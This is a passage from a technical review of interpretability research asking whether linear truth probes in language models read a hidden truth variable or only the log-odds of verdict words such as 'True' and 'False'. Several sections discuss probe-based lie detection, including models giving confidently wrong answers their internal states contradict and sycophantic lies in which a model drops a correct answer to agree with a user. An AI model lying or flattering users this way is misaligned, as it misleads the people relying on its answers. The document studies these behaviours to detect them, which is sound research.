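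A fully trained model has better output vectors, but the comparison still favors the probe, because logistic regression fits its vector to the labels while the log-odds use a fixed one. At the last layer, the fitted vector could be a weighted sum of the differences between the output vectors for "True" and "False", "correct" and "wrong", and many other pairs.

One remedy is to fit two probes of the same kind, one to truth labels and one to the model's own answers, and compare them on cases the model gets wrong. *From Directions to Cones* uses the model's "Yes" or "No" answers as training labels instead of the truth, so its directions alone can't show that a model stores truth separately from its answers.

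### Queries and probes on the same questions

Liu and colleagues made an early systematic comparison in 2023, using two models that were already old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They tested them on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false assertions written by crowdworkers (CREAK). They queried each model by comparing its probabilities for "true" and "false" on BoolQ and CREAK, and for the two options themselves on SciQ. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's final hidden state. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column shows the accuracy of a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, where averaging helped.

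| Dataset | Model | Query | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was. They call a disagreement confabulation when the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and heterogeneity when each method does well on different questions. They call it "deception" when the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong. They keep that term in quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions.

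On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and cases where only the query was right were almost as common as cases where only the probe was right. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. The probes were also better calibrated than the queries. When a GPT-J probe gave an answer a probability of 70%, that answer was correct about 70% of the time. The queries were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Liu and colleagues conclude that most mismatches come from different prediction pathways in the model, not from a hidden intent to give wrong answers.

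The largest gap, on CREAK, is also the least reliable. A model that called nearly every assertion true would score about 50% on a balanced set even if its log-odds ranked the assertions well. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought better prompts would probably change the CREAK results substantially. Supervision also mattered. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with their correct answers, its own answers scored higher than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lower by 1.7 on BoolQ.

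Part of the evidence for separate pathways is that averaging the query with the probe improves accuracy, which implies that the query contains information the probe missed. But the sizeable gains are on SciQ, where the query measures how likely the answer's text is. Where the query compares "true" with "false", averaging added at most 0.2 and 0.3 points. The study is therefore better evidence that truth probes differ from text likelihood than that they differ from affirmation log-odds.

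### Ranking answers to one question

A general preference for one verdict word can't affect the order of several answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Inside-Out*. For each question, their measure K is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another model grade them all.

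The probe reads the hidden state after a question and a proposed answer. Its training set covers 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly, and pairs each correct answer with a wrong one that the model also produced. Because both answers came from the model, it is harder for the probe to succeed by recognising unlikely text.

They compared it with the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and a measure they call P(True). For P(True), the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct, offering "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The measure is the probability of "A" when only those two letters are counted, so it does not use the token "True".

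P(True) was the best of the three token measures for every model and type of question, and the probe beat it every time. The probe's K was higher by 40% on average, but the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One of Gemma's questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine:

| Answer | Correct | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
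| Volvo | Yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

P(True) orders five of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe orders all eight correctly. Gekhman and colleagues count a perfect ordering as perfect knowledge, although the probe scores "Volvo" only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group" and a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both correct answers.

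For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. But the token account is about how likely the model is to say "True" or "Yes" when judging an answer, not how likely it is to generate that answer, so the comparison with P(True) matters more here.

That comparison is evidence against the probe merely reproducing the verdict log-odds. In early experiments, the probe did about as well when it was applied to the prompt that asks for a verdict, so the difference in prompts doesn't explain the gap. Training might explain it, because the probe was fitted on the 2,000 questions and P(True) was not. Gemma's prompt may also have contributed to its large gap. Gemma takes no separate system prompt, and simply joining the two parts of the question-answering prompt worked too poorly to use, but the researchers still joined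 the two parts for P(True).

### One hidden state, two readings

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) takes the probe score and the model's token probabilities from the same run, at the last token of the prompt. Each prompt tells a story, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and asks a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. The probe was fitted only on stories that agree with common sense. On 80 questions where the story conflicts with common sense, it was at least 96.9% accurate in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Decoding the intermediate states with the model's output step gave at most 58% accuracy, so the probe's accuracy did not come from ordinary "Yes"/"No" log-odds at those layers.

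The wording of the question affected the results almost as much as the method of measurement did. Qwen2.5-7B gave the story's answer 26% of the time when asked "Did X cause Y?", but 99% of the time when asked to choose between two causal directions labelled A and B. A defender of the deferred form could say that the probe predicts the model's answer to the A/B question.

The cut-off is also a problem. Two of the models answered "Yes" to all 80 questions, which guarantees an accuracy near 50% however well the log-odds rank the questions. When Ding and Zhang fitted a cut-off to Qwen2.5-7B's log-odds, a value of about −6 instead of 0 separated the calibration examples perfectly. They treat this as an artefact of the fit, but log-odds that separate the two answers perfectly contain the answer, at least on those examples. The study doesn't report an AUROC for the log-odds on the 80 questions,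 which would show whether the gap remains with a better cut-off.

Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question, and a probe fitted on one phrasing averaged only 67% on the others.

### Erasing the token direction

If the immediate form of the token account is right, a probe refitted after erasing the token direction should fall towards chance. With u = g(True) − g(False), the erasure replaces each last-layer state h with

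h′ = h − [(h · u) / (u · u)] u.

Now h′ · u = 0 for every statement, so "True" and "False" always have equal logits.

Suppose u = (1, −1). If true statements lie at (2, 0) and false ones at (1, 1), erasure moves both to (1, 1) and no probe can separate them. If they instead lie at (2, 1) and (0, 1), erasure moves them to (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and a probe along (1, 1) still works. The log-odds separate true from false statements perfectly in both cases before erasure, so only erasure distinguishes the two cases.

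Roger's removal of the difference in means would make a linear probe fail under either account. This test has an advantage over it because the vector u is computed from the model's weights without truth labels.

A probe that still works after the difference between "True" and "False" is removed might depend on other verdict words, such as "Yes", "correct" or the lower-case "true". The experimenter should therefore remove the differences for several pairs of opposing verdict words at once, and compare the result with removing an equal number of random directions. At a middle layer, this requires using the Jacobian to map the differences back from the output and removing the resulting vectors.

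The new probe also has to read the same layer as the edit, because later layers can rebuild what the edit removes. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe distinguished memorised text in Pythia-70M, and removing its direction at the fourth layer cut the signal there from 0.643 to 0.161. The signal had partly recovered by the sixth layer, and the model still recited the text.

Ding and Zhang tested how erasure changes the model's outputs, using 30 pairs of prompts in which swapping cause and effect reverses the answer. Near the end of Qwen2.5-7B, they removed the main direction along which paired states differ, which cut the divergence between the two next-token distributions by 96%. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. LEACE, a method designed to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to predict a label, cut the divergence by only 22%. If LEACE worked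 as intended, most of the difference in output did not depend on linearly readable information about the answer.

### The missing cosine

Nobody appears to have published the layer-by-layer cosine between a truth direction and the difference of the "True" and "False" unembedding vectors, although anyone with the model's weights could compute it. The nearest result is in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which examines a direction shared by factual errors and agreement with a user's wrong opinion. When this direction is multiplied by Gemma's unembedding vectors, one end promotes "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yup", "agreed" and "yes". In Qwen, the top words are Chinese words with similar meanings.

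We would expect that pattern if the token account is correct. But a list of top words doesn't show how much of the direction those words explain, and this direction comes partly from examples of agreeing with someone.

A cosine would need careful interpretation too. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size. A value of 0.1 would be far above chance, yet the token direction would make up only 1% of the probe's squared length. A more useful number is the correlation between the two scores,

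corr(w · h, u · h) = wᵀΣu / √[(wᵀΣw)(uᵀΣu)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If two coordinates of the state each have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, directions along them have a cosine of 0 but their scores correlate at 0.9.

The cosine similarity between probes also does not track behaviour reliably. Jayabahu found that the final-layer cosine between the ally and mixed probes stayed between 0.53 and 0.59 across four set-ups, although the share of false replies to rivals ranged from 47% to 100%.

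Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured a different angle, between a direction for "is true" and another for "is false". If a single log-odds axis explained both, the cosine between them would be −1. Across 16 models the cosine was less negative than that, especially for the probe that generalised best. But their data also include statements that are neither true nor false, which could cause the result. For example, if true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the others at (0, −1), the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true group is (1.5, 0.5), and the corresponding direction for the false group is (−1.5, 0.5). The cosine between these directions is −0.8, even though true and false statements differ along only one axis.

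### Does the model use what the probe reads?

If a probe separates true from false statements but its scores do not follow the token log-odds, the token account is wrong about that probe. The strong form of the latent account also requires that the model use the truth variable to produce its answers. If changing activations along that probe's direction never affects any output, the direction may be a by-product that no later layer uses, in which case neither account fits the probe.

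*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* presents the Minerva-7B ablations as a case where the truth can be read from the model's activations but the model doesn't use it. The study tests 25 facts, introducing a falsehood about each in five different ways. Minerva usually corrected a falsehood when the prompt stated it and asked for the truth, but it accepted 18 of the 25 when the prompt only presupposed them, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France". For 25 of its 29 wrong answers, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct name among the top ten tokens in at least one of layers 19 to 29. The researchers removed various directions throughout those layers and reran the prompts that had produced these 25 answers.

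| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Token of the false name | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Truth probe | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Token of the correct name | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Unrelated token | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |

Two people judged the answers produced after removing the false name or the random direction, without knowing which had been removed. Removing the false name also made three answers worse. With only 25 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 27% to 63%. Eighteen of the prompts use the same kind of presupposition.

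The zero result from removing the probe's direction is weaker evidence against the latent account than it looks. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 but only about 61% accurate in the layers where the researchers removed its direction. It had also learned to distinguish true premises from false ones, and removing a signal that a premise is false should, if anything, make the model more likely to accept the premise. A better test would remove the direction on prompts that Minerva answers correctly and count how often it starts to accept the falsehood. The researchers ran this test on the token of the correct name, and the name disappeared from 99 of 116 answers, but they did not run it on the probe.

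The tokens in this experiment are names of people and places, not "True" and "False". The experiment's success with the false name shows that blocking a particular wrong answer can let the model produce the right one, but not that an affirmation direction controls what the model accepts.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use such internal signals to correct errors in medical triage. Of their 400 patient messages, 144 involved an urgent hazard. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. These two figures are not directly comparable, because AUROC and detection rate are different measures. A better method of parsing the replies also raised the detection rate to 73%.

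The probe may also have scored well partly by detecting who wrote each message. Doctors wrote half of the messages, and real patients wrote the other half. Hazards appear in 66% of the doctors' messages and 6% of the patients', so a classifier that only identified the type of writer would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already scored 0.954 at layer 3, which would be early for the model to represent medical judgement but not writing style.

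The most successful intervention added a vector at layer 23. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and undid 5, no better than a random direction. Setting 20 hazard-related sparse-autoencoder features to the levels typical of detected hazards changed none of the model's classifications.

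These results show how hard it is to use a signal that a probe can read to improve the model's answers, but they don't show that the probe's direction has no effect on those answers. Basu and colleagues added the difference between the average states for detected and missed hazards. That vector had a cosine of 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless messages, and they did not steer along the latter.

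## Whether one direction serves all subjects, prompts and layers

If a model keeps a single truth variable, a probe fitted to city statements should also work on sums, on answers to questions and inside longer prompts. But this transfer wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because a probe that tracks a competent model's log-odds of "True" would transfer just as well. The informative tests keep the statement fixed and change the prompt to ask for a verdict or a false answer.

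### What a request for a verdict changes

Poulis and colleagues found almost orthogonal directions for bare statements and for statements in the prompt "Is the following correct? … Answer:", which adds words both before and after the statement. Their control prompts, also on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, show which addition matters.

| Before the statement | After it | Token read | Direction, compared with bare statements |
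|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | The statement's full stop | Closely aligned |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Colon | Almost orthogonal on simple facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Last full stop | Much the same as with the colon |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Colon | Low cosine, but higher than with the question |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Colon | Low cosine, but higher than with the question |

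The question hardly changes the direction at the statement's full stop, and adding "Answer:" can't change the model's state there because it comes later. So when the model processes the complete prompt, the direction for bare statements still separates true from false statements at the full stop, while a different direction separates them at the colon.

This makes it unlikely that the request creates the signal that probes find in bare statements. The direction at the colon looks more like a verdict the model computes from that signal, although some of the change comes from moving to a later token, since the nonsense sentence also produced it. There is also little sign that the request strengthens the signal. With the request, probes began to work at a later layer on some tasks, and their best AUROC was sometimes lower.

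Asking the model for an assessment helped a probe transfer between subjects. At layer 25, a probe fitted to sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements stood alone. When the prompts asked for an assessment, its mean AUROC on those facts was 0.96. The two control prompts without a question did not produce a similar gain. The token account explains this well, because a correct sum and a correct city statement lead to the same word when the model is about to give a verdict. But a model could also evaluate each subject separately and then represent the results in a common form.

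The directions at the colon were closely aligned across differently worded requests. One request asks whether the statement is "TRUE or FALSE", and another begins "Are you able to evaluate the following statement". The literal answer to the second is "Yes" whether the statement is true or false. If the model answered "Yes" in both cases, the direction could not encode the log-odds of "Yes", but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's replies.

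*How Context Shapes Truth* measures how a statement's truth vector changes when the prompt includes a relevant passage, such as a fact-check. Each prompt is an instruction to support or refute the statement, and the truth vector is the hidden state before a true reply minus the one before a false reply. In four models, the angle between the vectors with and without the passage was close to 90° in early layers, fell sharply in the middle ones, and then levelled off or rose again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

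These angles contain less information about truth than the name suggests. The vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and "refute" minus "support" for a false one, so relabelling a statement reverses both of its vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. It correlated only weakly with changes in P("True") − P("False"), but this is poor evidence against the token account, because a vector can rotate without any change in the component that affects the probabilities of those two words.

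Schouten and colleagues found that putting unrelated premises before a statement can also shift a probe's scores. Such premises would not change a variable that held only the statement's truth value, or the log-odds a careful judge would assign.

### Early layers and harder statements

The direction also changes with depth. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, probes fitted to affirmative city statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, and the ranking recovered in the middle layers as t_G overtook t_P. The early probes therefore tracked neither truth nor the final answer a competent model would give.

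Wording alone can produce some reversals. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a classifier based only on wording, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, got every statement wrong. A high number at the start presumably predicted truth in the first set and falsehood in the second. On the same transfer, the published difference-in-means probe for LLaMA-2-13B was 7% accurate, and the one for the 70B model was 55% accurate. The wording classifier was 35% accurate when trained on city statements and tested on negated ones, so wording alone would not produce a reversal as complete as the one in layers 4 to 10.

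*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to weak models. The team fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the team probed each model at only one layer, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, Poulis and colleagues found that t_G and t_P explain about equal shares of the truth-related variance at layer 12. A probe fitted to affirmative statements there should be near chance on negated ones, so some of the apparent effect of capability may be due to layer depth.

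Probes fitted to single claims also worked on claims joined by "and" or "or", though on several topics they did better with "and" than with "or". Bao and colleagues then applied the probes to exam questions that followed five worked examples. The probes' results were almost the same when three of the five examples had wrong answers. This could be evidence that the probes track truth rather than the model's reply, because models tend to imitate errors in their examples, as GPT-J did in the experiments of Halawi and colleagues. But Bao and colleagues don't report whether the errors affected the model's own answers.

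Probes transfer poorly when the model has to count. One task in Poulis and colleagues' study uses statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted to this task had an AUROC of 0.82, but one fitted to the two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city task. The model can evaluate the two-city version by checking each city, without counting, so the two tasks may not involve the same computation. If the model can't count reliably, its verdicts will be poor too, and the failed transfer won't help distinguish a truth variable from log-odds.

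### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more widely, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. The probes that transferred among these kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

One of these is the sycophantic lie. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its first answer to agree with the user. In the honest comparison, the user favours the model's first answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe that detects whether a reply is the expected one should score 0.5, and the researchers found a score close to that.

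The result is weaker evidence against the latent account than it seems, because a physics professor's opinion is evidence about the answer. The model may have revised its estimate of the truth, and then a truth variable would not separate the two cases either. The model gave in on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it was confident or had been right. But the low score persisted when Ying and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's first answer was correct, which counts against this explanation.

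In the other kind, which follows the request to pretend to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues count the unexpected *true* statement as the lie, so a probe for factual truth should score near 0 on these labels and a probe for the expected reply near 1. The ordinary probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they track partly factual truth and partly the expected reply, as do the probes that Jayabahu fitted only to honest replies. A probe fitted to this set alone scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it had partly learned factual truth with the sign reversed.

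Ying and colleagues take the success of their joint probe, fitted to all the domains together, as evidence that a general truth direction exists. But this probe has to score true statements high in ordinary conversation and low after a request for falsehoods, which it couldn't do using factual truth alone. It must use something closer to whether the statement is what the conversation calls for, and a token account could describe that as the verdict on whether the reply was acceptable.

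The joint probe had also been fitted to examples from every domain in the test, so it may be only a sum of domain-specific directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) used a harder test, fitting probes to all tasks except the one being tested, and performance dropped substantially on every task. Those probes predict whether the model's own answers are correct, which may be a less uniform property than the truth of a supplied statement. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a change of register left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a change of corpus impaired transfer.

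### Correlated scores and erased directions

Much of the case for separate truth directions rests on low cosines between them. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports no cosine above 0.31 between the directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in any of five models. Ying and colleagues show that this is weak evidence, because the cosine was near zero for most pairs of their domains, even where transfer was almost perfect, as from definitions to empirical facts (0.99). They instead use the Mahalanobis cosine, the correlation between two probes' scores on the same hidden states. It has the same formula as the correlation between a probe's scores and the log-odds, with a second probe in place of u and the covariance matrix of the test data as Σ.

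Suppose the states vary a lot along one axis, with variance 100, and hardly at all along another, with variance 0.01. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −24/26, or −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or 0.995, because the second coordinate barely affects either score. Real hidden states are similarly lopsided, with the variance in these experiments concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

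Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is weak evidence about truth in particular, because if a domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any other probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well there. Ying and colleagues found the same relationship in simulated data, without a language model. But since the ordinary cosine predicts transfer less well, the near-orthogonal directions for bare statements and verdict prompts should also be compared using the Mahalanobis cosine. Poulis and colleagues partly addressed this by testing transfer directly, and found that probes fitted to bare facts failed on the verdict prompts at only some layers.

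Erasure gives better evidence of separate directions than angles do. The researchers used LEACE to erase the difference between true and false in one domain, then fitted new probes in the others. If truth shifted the hidden state by the same vector in every domain, say (1, 0, 0), erasing it for definitions would also erase it for empirical facts. If truth shifted the state by (1, 1, 0) for definitions and (1, 0, 1) for empirical facts, projecting out the first vector would still leave a shift of (0.5, −0.5, 1) for empirical facts, which a new probe could detect.

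The researchers found the second pattern. Probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance, while new probes for the other kinds stayed perfect within their own domain but transferred to only some of the others. A model fitted to these results assigned most of the truth signal to directions shared by three to six domains. The researchers also removed the general directions first and found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere.

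Some of these directions may encode how the data were made. For every subject except ethics, a language model wrote true claims and then made them false, sometimes by adding "not" or "no" and sometimes by changing a name or number. Negation therefore predicts falsehood in these sets, and a probe can gain accuracy by detecting it.

### True, false and neither

The log-odds of "True" against "False" put every statement on one scale, which loses information. They are zero when each word has a probability of 45% and also when each has a probability of 0.1%, so they would not distinguish a model with balanced evidence about a statement from one that cannot interpret it.

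Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that models distinguish a third class of statements, "neither", which includes the researchers' test statements about invented cities, medicines and words. Ordinary truth probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when an added rule let them answer "neither" if a score didn't clearly fit one class. The researchers' own method fits one probe for each of the three classes and checks every token of the statement for the signal, rather than only the last.

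This third class helps to explain the angle between their "true" and "false" directions. The effective rank of the pair averaged 1.93, where 1 would mean opposite directions and 2 perpendicular ones. Under the usual definition of effective rank, and for vectors of equal length, this corresponds to a cosine of about −0.5, the value for three groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The result rules out a single score for everything about a statement's status, but it is compatible with one axis for true against false and another for whether the model recognises what the statement is about.

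A token account can accommodate this by using two quantities, the log-odds of "True" against all other tokens and the log-odds of "False" against all others. Both can be low at once, so their directions need not be opposites. However, when the models were asked to choose between the options, they did not handle the third class well and tended to overuse one label, which was "false" for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. The three-way probe was more accurate, though it was trained on labelled examples.

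### One variable, several or a mixture

These results rule out a latent account with one truth vector for every subject, prompt and layer. A collection of unrelated truth variables also fits poorly, because a probe fitted to single-operation sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, even without a request for a verdict. The remaining account is a mixture, in which subjects share part of their truth signal and each has a part of its own.

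Vicidomini's results on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, suggest how much the separate parts matter. On statements from the CounterFact dataset, a single axis had an AUROC of 0.792 and a full linear probe had 0.854. When the data also included common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, the single axis fell to 0.638, while the full probe stayed at 0.841 because it could combine several directions. Vicidomini also compared the angles between the axes for different categories of fact in 14 models and found similar arrangements in every pair of models, so the separate parts are not just noise.

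A mixture of shared and separate parts doesn't by itself favour the latent account. The shared part could be a truth value or a verdict, and the separate parts could be associations the model uses to reach it, such as the one between a city and its country. The signal at the full stop is better evidence that the shared part is more than a verdict the model is still forming, since the signal's direction barely depends on whether the prompt asks for a verdict. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues suggests the opposite, since its score has to change with what the user asked for.

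A model could also represent a single variable along several directions. For example, it could store a value along one direction at the full stop and copy it along another at the colon. Low cosines and failed transfer can't exclude this, but an intervention can test it. If both directions hold the same variable, changing the value along the first should change the value along the second by a matching amount. Marks and Tegmark edited activations at the full stop and altered the later verdict, which links the two positions, but they measured only the verdict.
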